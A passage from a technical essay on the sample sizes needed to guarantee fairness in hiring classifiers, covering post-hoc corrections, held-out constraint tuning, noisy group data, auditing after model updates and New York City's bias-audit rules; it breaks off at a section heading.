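Thomas and colleagues first tried this on simulated job applicants, predicting aptitude from résumé quality, both on scales from −3 to 3. They limited the difference between two groups' average prediction errors to 0.1, with δ = 0.05. The algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time with Hoeffding's inequality, but about 10,000 with Student's t-test. Hoeffding's inequality requires more data because it uses the full range of possible errors, while the t-test uses their observed variance. The t-test's guarantee is only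 approximate, but the share of unfair solutions stayed below 5% in their 200 trials.

They then used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Ordinary linear regression overpredicted men's grades relative to women's by 0.28 grade points. The t-test version, with a limit of 0.05, reduced the difference to 0.03 but made predictions slightly less accurate overall.

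In a classification task on the same records, the algorithm had to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0 while meeting one of five fairness requirements. At every sample size, both the Hoeffding and the t-test versions returned unfair classifiers in fewer than 5% of 250 trials, though with little data they often returned no classifier. Fairlearn, which implements Agarwal and colleagues' method, often returned unfair classifiers when trained on little data, even for demographic parity, which it is designed to enforce. The limits on disparity were generous, at 0.15 for demographic parity and 0.2 for equal opportunity.

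Returning nothing is acceptable only if the employer has something to fall back on, such as the old screening rule. The guarantee limits the probability that a run returns an unfair classifier, and a run that returns nothing counts as a success. If an employer's training method always produces classifiers that exceed the disparity limit, the test still passes up to 5% of them, and every classifier the employer receives is unfair. Rerunning the algorithm until something passes makes an unfair result more likely, unless the employer divides δ among the attempts. Thomas and colleagues make this correction in a different algorithm, which tests several candidates on the same data.

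The safety test also differs from an ordinary significance test in requiring evidence that the disparity is within the limit, rather than evidence of a violation. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* reports a violation only when chance is an unlikely explanation for the measured disparity. If a classifier rejects 90% of the population, that test cannot find a group to be at a disadvantage unless the group has at least 35 members, because in a smaller group even complete rejection is too likely to happen by chance. A classifier that rejects everyone in a group of 34 therefore passes the significance test. The safety test, using Hoeffding's inequality, would not approve any classifier on a group of that size unless the limit on disparity were above 0.23.

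## Can held-out data be used to correct the classifier as well as to test it?

An employer whose classifier fails the audit can retrain it, but repeated retraining gradually turns the audit sample into training data. The employer can instead keep the trained classifier and use the held-out data to adjust its outputs. This adjustment has so few parameters, only four for equalized odds, that there is little room to overfit. The guarantee on disparity then no longer depends on the hypothesis class, but the guarantee on error gets weaker.

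### Training on one half and correcting on the other

Woodworth and colleagues split the sample in half. They use the first half to train a classifier under a limit on equalized-odds disparity, as in their lower bound. They use the second half to fit a post-hoc correction without changing the classifier. The correction sets four probabilities of selection, one for each combination of the two groups and two original predictions. It uses no other features, so the employer can refit it as new results come in without retraining the classifier.

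Suppose that the trained classifier has these rates on the held-out half:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 5% |
| Group B | 70% | 10% |

The disparity is 0.10 and the error is 8.6%. The most accurate correction that removes all the disparity leaves group B's predictions unchanged and makes group A's less accurate. It randomly keeps 86% of the group A applicants the classifier selected and randomly selects 6% of those the classifier rejected. Group A's true positive rate becomes 0.86 × 80% + 0.06 × 20% = 70%, and its false positive rate becomes 0.86 × 5% + 0.06 × 95% = 10%. These rates match group B's, but the error has risen to 14%.

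Equal opportunity adds less error because it allows the false positive rates to differ. The employer could lower group A's true positive rate to 70% by rejecting an eighth of its selected applicants at random, which would give an error of 10.0%. Alternatively, it could raise group B's rate to 80% by selecting a third of its rejected applicants, which would give an error of 10.8%.

### What happens to the two guarantees

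If r is the original classifier's selection rate in some cell, the corrected rate is

p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) r,

where p₁ and p₀ are that group's selection probabilities for people whom the classifier selected and rejected. The same formula holds on the sample and in the population, so the gap between the corrected sample rate and the corrected population rate is |p₁ − p₀| times the original gap. Since p₁ and p₀ are probabilities, this factor is at most 1. A margin that holds for the uncorrected classifier therefore holds for every possible correction at once, even though the employer picks the correction after looking at the data.

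With 10,000 held-out applicants, the margin for equalized odds is 0.15, the same as for a plain audit. If an audit finds a disparity of 0.10, the true disparity could be as high as 0.25. If the classifier is corrected so that its held-out disparity is zero, the true disparity is at most 0.15 with 95% confidence.

Woodworth and colleagues get their guarantee in a slightly different way. Every correction is a random mixture of 16 fixed rules, because there are 2⁴ ways to assign "select" or "reject" to the four combinations. Uniform convergence over 16 rules adds only a constant. Their Theorem 1 compares the corrected classifier with the best perfectly fair classifier in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most a constant times

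√( (v + ln(1/δ)) / nP ),

and the disparity is at most a constant times

√( ln(1/δ) / nP ),

where v is the VC dimension of the class and P is the share of the smallest cell. The theorem needs n to be at least of order ln(1/δ)/P, and both disparity limits have to be of order √(ln(1/δ)/nP). To keep the excess error within ε and the disparity within α, it is enough to have a sample of order

(v/ε² + 1/α²) / P.

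The table compares this with using one sample for everything, leaving out constants and the confidence level.

| Sample size for | One step | Training, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Excess error ε | v/ε² | v/(ε²P) |
| Disparity α | v/(α²P) | 1/(α²P) |

At equal tolerances, the one-step bounds require 1/P times as much data for disparity as for error. With the correction, error instead requires v times as much data as disparity, and the complexity of the class affects only the error bound.

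The total doesn't fall when the two tolerances are equal, because the larger entry in each column is v/P divided by the squared tolerance. The correction saves data when the employer can accept more excess error than disparity, for example because the law strictly limits disparity but the employer has some flexibility on accuracy. With v = 100, α = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the one-step sample size is about 250,000/P and the two-step size is 12,500/P, again ignoring constants.

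### How the small cell's cost moves into the error

The 1/P in the error bound comes from Lemma 4 of the same paper. Under that lemma, any classifier with disparity α has a correction that removes all of the disparity and raises the error by at most α. The proof gives both groups the lower of the two true positive rates and the higher of the two false positive rates, as in the example above. This is always possible for a classifier that does better than chance, because mixing its decisions with "select everyone" and "select no one" can make its rates worse by any amount needed. Error is a weighted average of the cells' mistake rates, and none of these rises by more than α, so the error can't either.

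The classifier from the first step may have a true disparity of order √(v/nP), because that step still searches the whole class. Removing this disparity can add as much error. Having few samples in the small cell then reduces accuracy instead of causing disparity, and in the example only the larger group loses accuracy.

Sometimes the correction adds little error. In the lower-bound example from the same paper, the algorithm returns a classifier that looks perfect on the sample but misses 3% of the qualified members of group B. Rejecting 3% of group A's selected applicants at random equalises the rates and raises the error from 0.06% to 0.6%. The only fair classifier in H has an error of 3%. The corrected classifier can do better because it doesn't have to belong to H.

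Woodworth and colleagues describe their procedure as optimal up to constant factors, but they don't prove a lower bound on its excess error. Some dependence on P does seem unavoidable, because exact equalized odds requires the same true and false positive rates in both groups. If an employer has learned to recognise only 70% of the qualified people in group B, the smaller group, at a given false positive rate, they can't recognise more than 70% in group A at that rate.

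For the employer's 20,000 applicants, the theory gives no useful limit on the excess error. A class with complexity 5/√n, trained on half the data, has a margin of more than 1 on its equalized-odds disparity, so Lemma 4 puts no limit on how much accuracy the correction could lose. The employer can still measure the corrected classifier's error to within 0.018, by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 16 rules, but can't tell how far that error is from the error of the best fair classifier in H.

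### Why training still needs a fairness constraint

Training for accuracy alone and correcting afterwards can fail badly, even though four numbers can remove any disparity. Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which half of the population is qualified. Group membership matches the label for 95% of people, a test result matches it for 90%, and the two are independent given the label. The most accurate classifier ignores the test and selects everyone in one group and no one in the other, which gives it an error of 5% and a disparity of 1.

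The correction uses only the prediction and the group, which here carry the same information. It cannot distinguish qualified from unqualified members of a group, so it can do no better than select the same share of each group, with an error of 50%. Following the test result would have satisfied equalized odds exactly with an error of 10%. Even a loose fairness constraint in the first step would have ruled out the group-only classifier and led the algorithm to use the test result.

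In this example, the classifier loses the information when it reduces its estimate to a yes or no. Hardt and colleagues showed that correcting the best possible probability scores gives the best fair classifier, because those scores keep the information from the test. But a restricted class can lose that information too. In a second example from Woodworth and colleagues, a linear score limited to one feature selects group membership, and no correction can recover the test result.

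According to *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing* (Xian and Zhao, 2024), an empirical study by Cruz and Hardt suggests that such failures are rare in real data and that correcting a classifier after training can give better combinations of accuracy and fairness than constraining it during training.

The constrained first step can also take too long to compute. Woodworth and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, finding a linear classifier close to the best fair one can take exponential time in the worst case. They propose a weaker requirement on only the correlations between score, group and label. Under this requirement, an employer using linear scores with squared loss can train without a constraint and correct the classifier afterwards without losing accuracy.

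### Why fairness is easier to correct than accuracy

Held-out data can measure both error and disparity without any complexity term, but the employer can use the measurement to correct disparity more easily than error. The target of zero disparity is known in advance, and any classifier can reach it with a few adjustments. If one group's selection rate is ten points too high, the employer can lower it by rejecting some of that group's selected members at random, whatever features the classifier uses and whatever caused the disparity.

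The lowest achievable error depends on the population and the class H, and it isn't known in advance. An employer who measures an error of 14% can't tell from that figure whether another classifier would achieve 5%. Even if the employer knew, four probabilities would not make a classifier use an informative feature that it ignores. Finding the best classifier requires comparing the members of H, and the data needed for that comparison grow with the complexity of H.

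The argument depends on having a simple adjustment that reaches the target while keeping the error low. Equalized odds and demographic parity have one, but other requirements may not, such as recall of at least 95% for each of many product categories.

### Setting the constraint weights on held-out data

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) extends the two-sample idea to constraints without such a correction. Its algorithm, like Agarwal and colleagues', is a game in which one player chooses models and the other weights the penalties for violating constraints. The first player uses a training set and the second uses a separate validation set, whereas both players in the earlier algorithm use the same data.

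The players may also use different versions of the constraints. Training by gradient descent needs smooth penalties, so the first player can use smooth upper bounds on the violations while the second measures violations from the model's actual decisions. As before, the result is a random mixture of models from different rounds.

To see why this helps, suppose that the weights may take only a finite number of values. Each setting of the weights leads to one model, which depends only on the training data. The possible models therefore form a list that is fixed before anyone looks at the validation set, and uniform convergence over the list costs only the logarithm of its length. With m constraints, a grid fine enough for accuracy ε has a length that grows like (1/ε)^m. Cotter and colleagues compare the resulting bound with the usual one, when both data sets have a size proportional to n:

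| Data used for the constraints | Bound on the gap, up to constants |
|---|---|
| The training set | R_n(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) |
| A separate validation set | √( (m ln(1/ε) + ln(m/δ)) / n ) |

The number of constraints replaces the complexity of the class in the bound. This greatly improves the bound for a neural network with two constraints, but could worsen it for a simple linear rule with dozens. A second version of the algorithm avoids the grid and has a similar bound, with ln n in place of ln(1/ε), but it requires strongly convex losses, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

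The constants in these bounds include the effect of the small cell. The full formula multiplies the margin by the range of the inverse-probability weights, which reach 1/0.02 = 50 for qualified members of group B. For the employer's 10,000 validation applicants, two constraints and ε = 0.01, it gives a margin of about 2, which is too large to be useful. Conditioning on the cell counts solves this, as it did for the earlier bounds. The formula allows for 2.5 billion models on the list and gives these margins for equal opportunity:

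| Use of the 20,000 applicants | Margin |
|---|---|
| One sample for everything | 0.77 |
| Constraint weights set on a held-out half | 0.34 |
| Post-hoc correction fitted on a held-out half | 0.14 |

These margins limit the difference between the violation on the validation set and the violation in the population. Whether the violation on the validation set is itself close to zero is a separate matter, and here the complexity of the class comes back. The theorem assumes that some model satisfies every constraint with a margin γ to spare, and that

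ε + 2G_train + G_val ≤ γ/2,

where ε now stands for how far the game is from equilibrium, G_train is the uniform bound for the whole class on the training set and G_val is the bound for the listed models on the validation set. If the employer limits equal-opportunity disparity to 0.1, rejecting everyone satisfies the limit with 0.1 to spare, so G_train has to be below 0.025. On half of the employer's data it is more than 1. The theorem then doesn't promise that the algorithm will find a model with low disparity, though the employer can check on the validation set whether it has. The bound on excess error also contains G_train.

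Cotter and colleagues tested the idea with simpler algorithms that the theorems don't cover. The baseline gave all the data to both players, while the new method gave half to each. The table shows test error and the largest constraint violation on the test set for the first of their two algorithms, averaged over 100 runs.

| Data set and model | No constraint | One data set | Two data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
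| Communities and Crime, linear | 14.2%, 0.300 | 17.3%, 0.022 | 19.9%, below 0.01 |
| Business Entity Resolution, lattice | 15.6%, 0.278 | 22.2%, 0.073 | 22.1%, 0.072 |
| Adult, neural network | 15.6%, 0.075 | 15.6%, 0.011 | 16.9%, 0.005 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 35.3%, 0.046 | 35.3%, 0.038 | 37.8%, 0.004 |

On COMPAS, where the constraint was a form of equal opportunity, using two data sets cut the violation from 0.038 to 0.004 and raised the error by 2.5 points. With one data set, the constraint had almost no effect. The unconstrained network's violation was 0.046 on the test set but only 0.004 on its own training data, so a penalty had little to correct. The CelebA networks that fitted every training label had the same problem. Validation data keep the constraint active because the network hasn't fitted them.

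Business Entity Resolution, a Google data set for matching descriptions of businesses, showed almost no gain. With the second algorithm, the violation was again unchanged, at about 0.04, while the error rose from 23.2% to 26.7%. The paper doesn't explain this, but one likely reason is that the task has 19 constraints, including a minimum recall for each of 16 countries, which give the second player more weights to overfit. Also, the largest of 19 noisy violations tends to be above zero even when the model meets every constraint in the population.

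The higher error in the other three cases has at least two causes. The model learns from half as much data, and a constraint that holds on new people may reduce accuracy more than one that holds only in training. The experiments don't separate these causes or include the simpler alternative of keeping all the data together and making the limit stricter. In a simulation with a minimum recall of 97%, the two-data-set method helped most with the largest neural network and least with a linear model, as one would expect from the bounds.

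### Correcting without new labels

Like an audit, a correction for demographic parity needs no labels. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, use a labelled sample to estimate each person's probability of a positive label, and a separate unlabelled sample to adjust the decision thresholds. With two groups and two classes, the best fair rule has a single unknown number, β. It selects members of group A whose probability is at least

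1/2 + β/(2P_A),

and members of group B whose probability is at least

1/2 − β/(2P_B),

where P_A and P_B are the groups' shares. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and β = 0.02, the thresholds are 0.51 and 0.40. Group B's threshold moves nine times as far, because changing its selection rate by one point affects a ninth as many people.

The fairness guarantee holds for any population and any estimate of the probabilities. If the estimates are bad, the classifier will be inaccurate but still close to parity. The method also adds a small random number to each estimate so that people with identical scores don't all cross the threshold together.

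Choosing thresholds on the held-out data doesn't widen the disparity margin either. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the gap for all thresholds on a fixed score at once, and its bound is the same as Hoeffding's for a single threshold. The employer can therefore train on all 20,000 labelled applicants and set the thresholds on later applicants whom nobody has assessed. Setting them with a margin of 0.05 takes the same 15,600 people as the audit.

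Regression models can also be trained on labelled data and corrected for fairness on unlabelled data. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) bounds both unfairness and excess risk by a term that falls like 1/√T, where T is the number of unlabelled examples, plus a term for the error in estimating the underlying regression. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) also uses labelled data for training and unlabelled data to set its fairness multipliers.

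Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, generalise this kind of correction to any requirement that is linear in the classifier's decision probabilities. If some classifier satisfies all the constraints strictly, one multiplier per constraint describes the best solution. Two groups and two classes give 8 constraints for demographic parity and 16 for equalized odds, regardless of the size of the original model. Their bounds add a term for the correction to a term for any errors in the original model's estimates.

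Even a correction with few parameters needs enough people in each cell. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) divides people into intervals and corrects the predictions within each one. Narrower intervals compare more similar people but are more likely to contain no one from the smaller group. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) adapts several corrections for a university that flags at-risk students with a vendor's model it can't change. One fits a separate adjustment for each group but, for very small groups, moves that adjustment towards the one for everyone combined, so the groups with the least data get the least group-specific correction.

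### When group data are noisy

People may reveal their group only if nobody can be certain that their answer is true. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, assume that a randomizing device sometimes replaces the true group with another. If the device keeps the true group 73% of the time, 77% of the applicants whom the employer has recorded as group B would actually belong to group A. If the classifier doesn't use the recorded group, a true difference of 0.20 in selection rates then appears as only 0.04.

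Because the employer knows the probability of a replacement, it can work backwards from the recorded groups to the true rates. Mozannar and colleagues use this method in both steps of the earlier procedure. They first train a classifier that ignores the recorded group, then fit a correction that uses the recorded group but aims for equal rates between the true groups. Applying the ordinary correction to the recorded groups would not ensure equal rates between the true groups.

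As before, the complexity term appears in the bound on the corrected classifier's error but not in the bound on its disparity. But noise greatly increases the number of samples a small cell requires. The disparity margin is proportional to 1/(P²√n), so the required sample size grows like 1/P⁴. For the employer's 20,000 applicants, the bound is over 1,000, which is too large to be informative. The method did better in an experiment that predicted income on the Adult data with gender as the group. The corrected classifier had lower disparity than the uncorrected one at every privacy level, but it was also less accurate.

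In other cases, some people report their group and others don't. Mozannar and colleagues show that training can then use everyone's data to reduce error and only the data from those who reported to control disparity. For equalized odds, the measured rates remain valid if the decision to report depends only on group and label. If qualified members of group B with weak test results are less likely to report than those with strong results, the measured rate is biased, and collecting more data of the same kind won't fix it.

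### When the classifier cannot use group membership

The four-probability correction requires each applicant's group at the moment of decision. An employer may not have this information, or the law may forbid using it. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of credit card companies, which they say have no right to ask applicants about race but must still prove that their decisions don't discriminate. They note that the two-step correction can't be applied if the group is never available at prediction time.

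The employer can still use the method of Cotter and colleagues, because it uses the group only to measure violations during training. The final classifier is a mixture of trained models and takes the group as an input only if the employer included it among their features. The employer would have to accept the 0.34 margin instead of 0.14, and would still need group records for the validation applicants.

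A post-hoc correction can also use an estimate of each person's group. Xian and Zhao train one model to predict labels and another to predict groups from the remaining features. They then add a "fairness cost", a weighted sum of the person's predicted group probabilities, to the loss of each decision and fit the weights by linear programming. This second stage uses the predictions in place of labels and recorded groups, so it needs neither. Its sampling error doesn't depend on the complexity of the two models, but its bound requires a sample of order 1/P² instead of 1/P.

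The complexity still matters because it affects the quality of the group predictions. If these predictions are wrong, the disparity can exceed its limit by the average error in the predicted probability divided by the cell share. For equal opportunity, the relevant prediction is the probability that someone is a qualified member of group B. With a cell share of 0.02, an average error of one percentage point can add 0.5 to the disparity. This term disappears if the predictions are calibrated, meaning that among people with the same predictions, the actual share in each cell matches the predicted share. But checking calibration requires data with recorded groups and, for equal opportunity, labels.

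Wrong group predictions can also reduce accuracy, especially under strict limits. If the prediction error permits 0.01 of extra disparity, the bound on the excess error is 0.18 with a limit of 0.1 and 0.67 with a limit of 0.02. Xian and Zhao construct a case that matches this dependence on the limit up to a constant. Hou and Zhang's result for classifiers that can't use group membership has a similar term in 1/α.

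*CAFP* (2026) avoids using group data at prediction time by querying the model twice for each person and averaging over counterfactual versions of the record. The method has no fairness parameter to tune, so held-out data can be used to test the result but not to adjust the disparity to a chosen level.

Random decisions can also be an obstacle, even where using group membership is lawful. In the first example, the employer would turn down 14% of the selected members of group A by lottery. Xian and Zhao acknowledge that this may be hard to justify in fields such as criminal justice, because people with identical records can receive different decisions. A deterministic rule avoids the lottery, but it may achieve only approximate parity when many people share the same score.

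## Does an audit still hold after the model is updated?

An audit on held-out data covers only the classifier it tested, which must have been finished before anyone looked at the audit sample. If the employer retrains its classifier every month on new applicants, January's audit alone does not cover February's version. The auditor must either measure again or obtain a guarantee in advance that covers later versions.

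### Why the complexity of the class returns

The auditor could run February's version on January's audit sample. If nobody used that sample to build the new version, the margin for a single classifier still applies. But a model's owner often supplies the audit records, and so knows who is in them. The owner could build an update that repeats every decision on the 10,000 audited applicants and rejects all other members of group B. A second audit on the same sample would find the same disparity as the first, although the true disparity would be about as large as group A's selection rate. A developer who keeps whichever changes look good on the audited applicants can accidentally cause a milder version of this problem.

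To cover every update the employer might make, the auditor needs uniform convergence over the class of possible updates, so the margin again depends on that class's complexity. For a demographic-parity margin of 0.05, auditing one fixed classifier requires 8,200 randomly drawn applicants, while covering the employer's whole class requires about 940,000. If the employer might replace its linear rule with a neural network, the auditor has to use the network's complexity rather than the linear rule's.

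### A formal model of permitted updates

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, the owner gives the auditor a random sample of people with the current model's decisions, and names the set of models it may switch to, called the strategic class F. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model made the current decisions. The "prospect class" consists of the models in F whose demographic-parity disparity is within a tolerance ε of the current model's. If no model in F matches the current disparity exactly, the closest one serves as the reference. A weak audit finds one model in the prospect class, and a strong audit finds them all.

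The auditing risk of a proposed model is meant to measure the distance between its disparity and the current model's, minus the same distance for the closest match in F. The printed formula instead takes the proposed model's own disparity and subtracts the closest match's distance. When F contains the current model, that distance is zero, so a fair model would get a lower risk than one that preserves the current disparity. The appendix uses the difference between the proposed and current models' disparities, which fits the paper's aim.

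The auditor picks the model in F whose disparity on the sample is closest to the current model's. This works if every model in F has a sample disparity within ε/3 of its true disparity. For a finite F, the paper's sufficient sample size is of order

(18/ε²) ln(8|F|/δ).

With 20 possible updates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 58,000 people from the smaller group. Measuring 20 listed models to within 0.05 takes about 1,500 members of group B in a random sample. Requiring accuracy of ε/3 instead of ε accounts for a factor of nine in the difference, and looser constants account for the rest.

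The formula uses the smaller group's size because that largely determines the margin. The margin for one classifier is proportional to √(1/m_A + 1/m_B), and if m is the smaller count, the sum inside the root lies between 1/m and 2/m. With 1,000 members of each group, the margin is 0.061, and an unlimited number of people from group A would reduce it only to 0.043. Counting each group separately also keeps the guarantee valid if the owner changes the proportions of the groups in the sample.

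For infinite classes, the paper introduces the SP dimension, named after statistical parity, another term for demographic parity. Suppose that F can label v people in every possible way, with a of them in one group and b in the other. The VC dimension counts all 2ᵛ labellings. The SP dimension is meant to merge labellings that treat the groups in equivalent ways, which leaves

2ᵛ + v − 2ᵃ − 2ᵇ,

and it is the base-2 logarithm of this number. For straight lines in the plane and three people, two of them in the same group, the count falls from 8 to 5 and the dimension from 3 to 2.3. The saving is never much larger. Whenever both groups are present, the count is at least 2ᵛ⁻¹, so merging lowers the dimension by at most one. A class that is expensive to learn is therefore also expensive to audit in this way, and a class with infinite VC dimension has no finite bound.

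With s for the SP dimension and P for the smaller group's share of the sample, Theorem 4 gives a sufficient total of order

s ln(1/ε) / (P(1 − P)ε²).

It also states that order s/ε² examples are necessary, but the proof in the appendix establishes only a lower bound of min(d_A, d_B)/(32ε), where d_A and d_B count the members of each group among the people whom F can label in every way. With 50 people from each group and ε = 0.05, the proof shows that about 31 members of the smaller group are necessary, whereas s/ε² is about 40,000. The two-coin argument gives a 1/ε² requirement for estimating a disparity, but without the factor s. A guarantee for every later version needs uniform convergence over the whole class, but a weak audit may not, because it has to find only one suitable model.

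Strong auditing is also difficult because the auditor must include every model whose disparity is within ε of the current model's and exclude all others. When the difference is almost exactly ε, no fixed sample size is enough to decide reliably whether to include the model. A workable definition would let the auditor leave models near this cut-off undecided.

The paper's experiments replaced a logistic regression with neural networks or random forests, using the COMPAS data and school records. They used a finite set of models drawn from each new class, and in two settings only 7.5% and 12.5% of these models preserved the original disparity. With 1,000 examples, the estimated disparity was off by 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the school records. Both errors exceed 0.005, the paper's tolerance for deciding whether two models match.

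### Thresholds on a score

The audit needs far fewer samples when the developer can change only one number. Suppose the employer's model gives each applicant a score, the employer selects everyone above a threshold, and later versions may change only the threshold.

Suppose four applicants, ranked from highest score to lowest, belong to groups A, B, A and B. A threshold can select the top 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them, so only 5 of the 16 possible labellings can occur. The disparities in selection rate are 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 0. With n applicants, thresholds can produce at most n + 1 of the 2ⁿ labellings, and their VC dimension is 1.

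Even n + 1 overstates the number of effectively different thresholds, because neighbouring thresholds select nearly the same people and so have nearly the same sampling error. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, used earlier to set thresholds, accounts for this. The table shows the sample size needed for a demographic-parity margin of 0.05.

| What the audit covers | Members of group B | All applicants |
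|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 820 | 8,200 |
| Every threshold on the score | 1,560 | 15,600 |
| Every threshold, using Theorem 4 | 297,000 | 3.0 million |

Covering every threshold takes less than twice as many people as covering one. The larger sample also covers the use of a different threshold for each group, since the inequality applies to each group separately. The last row uses an SP dimension of 1 and the constants printed in the theorem, so it mainly shows how loose a general bound can be for a simple class.

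The paper's lower-bound proof also doesn't cover thresholds. It relies on Lemma 3 to find one person in each group. That lemma states that a largest set of people whom the class can label in every way must include people from both groups, but for thresholds, the largest such set is a single person.

The guarantee for thresholds no longer holds once the employer retrains the score, because the new score may rank people differently and the audit measured only the old ranking.

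### What an update has to preserve

A demographic-parity audit remains valid after an update only if the difference between the groups' selection rates stays the same, though individual decisions may change. If the old version selects 30% of group A and 25% of group B, and the new one selects 40% and 35%, the disparity is still 5 percentage points, but the equal-opportunity disparity may have changed. The population also has to stay the same, as for all the earlier guarantees.

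An earlier approach by Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang required the updated model to repeat the old model's decisions on the audited people. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* criticises this as too restrictive. If the model must come from a known class, the audited people can be chosen so that the decisions about them almost determine the model, but then the owner can hardly change it. Without a limit on the class of models, an update could reject every unaudited member of group B and still meet the requirement.

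A more practical rule limits the share of decisions that an update may change within each group. If the share is at most c_A in group A and c_B in group B, the disparity can change by at most c_A + c_B. A limit on the overall share is much weaker for a small group. An update that changes 1% of all decisions could change 10% of those in group B and move the disparity by up to 0.10.

This rule takes little data to check when an update is small. The auditor runs both versions on new people whose data the developer hasn't used. If all of 370 people from each group get the same decision from both versions, the disparity has changed by less than 0.02, with 95% confidence. Measuring the new version's disparity to within 0.02 from scratch would take about 9,200 people from each group. The comparison needs fewer people because the share whose decision changes is close to zero and so has low variance,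 as with fast rates. The auditor should compare each version with the one that passed the full audit, since twelve successive changes of 0.02 could add up to 0.24.

### Three policies for later versions

The employer can collect a fresh audit sample for each version, collect one sample large enough for the whole class, or limit what an update may change. The comparison below uses a demographic-parity margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence.

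| Policy | Applicants needed | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample for each version | 8,200 per version | Any kind of model, once it is finished |
| One sample for the whole class | 940,000 once | Every version in the class, even one tuned on the sample |
| Only the threshold may change | 15,600 once | Every threshold on the audited score |

The 95% in the first row applies to each version separately. If twelve monthly audits all have to be right with 95% confidence, each needs about 13,700 applicants, or 165,000 in total. On this basis, the single large sample needs fewer applicants only after about 55 versions, which is more than four years of monthly updates. The employer can also use each fresh sample for training after its audit, as long as the next audit uses new people. The main disadvantage of fresh samples is that every release has to wait for new data.

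Under the second policy, the auditor still has to run each new version on the stored sample, because the guarantee makes the measured disparity trustworthy but doesn't make every model in the class fair. The third policy needs the least data over time, but it prevents the employer from improving the score. An employer could combine policies by freely adjusting the threshold between full audits and collecting a fresh sample whenever it retrains the score.

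### New York City's yearly audit

New York City bars employers from using an automated hiring tool more than a year after its last bias audit (Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*). The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, then divides each category's rate by the rate of the most selected category to get its impact ratio (*§ 5-300 Definitions*). For tools that produce scores, the share of people in a category who score above the sample's median replaces the selection rate. An auditor may leave a category with less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios, but the published summary must include the auditor's justification and the category's size and rate.

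*§ 5-302 Data Requirements*, in the Rules of the City of New York, normally requires the audit to use historical data from the tool's use. Employers may pool their records, and the audit may use test data if there are too few records for statistical significance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets no standard for statistical significance, forbids inferred demographic data and requires no particular action if the results look bad, according to its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). These rules set a yearly deadline for audits but don't mention model updates. In December 2025, a State Comptroller's audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

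If a vendor updates a tool every quarter, a year of historical records mixes the decisions of four versions. One version's bias towards a group can cancel out another's bias against it, and the average may not describe any of them. Running the current version on past applicants would avoid this mixing.

The 2% cut-off is also a poor match for the bounds, which depend on the number of people in a category, not its share of the data. In one of the city's worked examples, 41 applicants are Native American or Alaska Native, about 1.6% of the total, so the auditor could leave them out. Their selection rate is 44% and their impact ratio is 0.85. Even if the highest category's rate is exact, a normal approximation gives a range of about 0.56 to 1.14 for the true ratio. That range extends well below 0.8, the usual US threshold for adverse impact, called the "four-fifths rule" in Dunham (2026), *Your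 AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

Another of the city's examples has only 168 applicants, four of whom are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00, but if one of those three had scored below it, the ratio would have been 0.67. But in a pool of a million applicants, a category with a 1.9% share would have 19,000 members. The auditor could measure its selection rate to within 0.01 and still be allowed to omit its impact ratio.

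Measuring one category's selection rate to within 0.05 takes about 740 people from that category, or about 37,000 applicants if the category makes up 2% of the pool. If four versions of the model are used equally over a year, measuring the rate that precisely for each version from its own records would take about 148,000 applicants in total.

Pooling employers' records helps reach such numbers, but the pooled rate can hide differences between jobs. The city doesn't require the records to come from the same type of position. Dunham reports on a Stanford study of 4 million applications to 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor. The study found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool's selection rates violated the four-fifths rule for their group, which the pooled figures did not show. Checking each position separately makes the samples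 small again. The study's positions averaged about 2,350 applications each, so a category with a 2% share would have 47, enough to measure its selection rate only to within 0.20.

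## Can a bound that uses the data or the algorithm lower the sample requirement?

The uniform bounds are useless for a large neural network. They hold for every classifier in a class that can fit any labels, so their margins exceed 1.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that VC bounds for neural networks grow at least as fast as the number of parameters. A standard ResNet-18 has almost 70 times as many parameters as CelebA has training photographs. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) raises the same objection to bounds based on Rademacher complexity or the size of the weights. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) says better proofs would not help. It cites a 2019 result by Nagarajan and Kolter that any uniform bound over a class fixed in advance must fail for deep networks, because the class contains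 models that memorise noise.

A bound above 1 doesn't show that a network needs more data. The CelebA networks that fitted every training label still had a test error of only about 5%. Leroux and colleagues describe a family of narrower bounds, which look only at the models that training actually visits. Most have roughly the form

gap ≲ √( (complexity of those models + their dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

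In the bound for a disparity, the number of people in each cell replaces n. A smaller numerator reduces the sample requirement for both error and disparity. It can make a useless bound useful, but disparity can still need about 1/P times as much data as error. To change that ratio, a method would have to use data from people outside the small cell to learn about those in it.

### Distance from a prior

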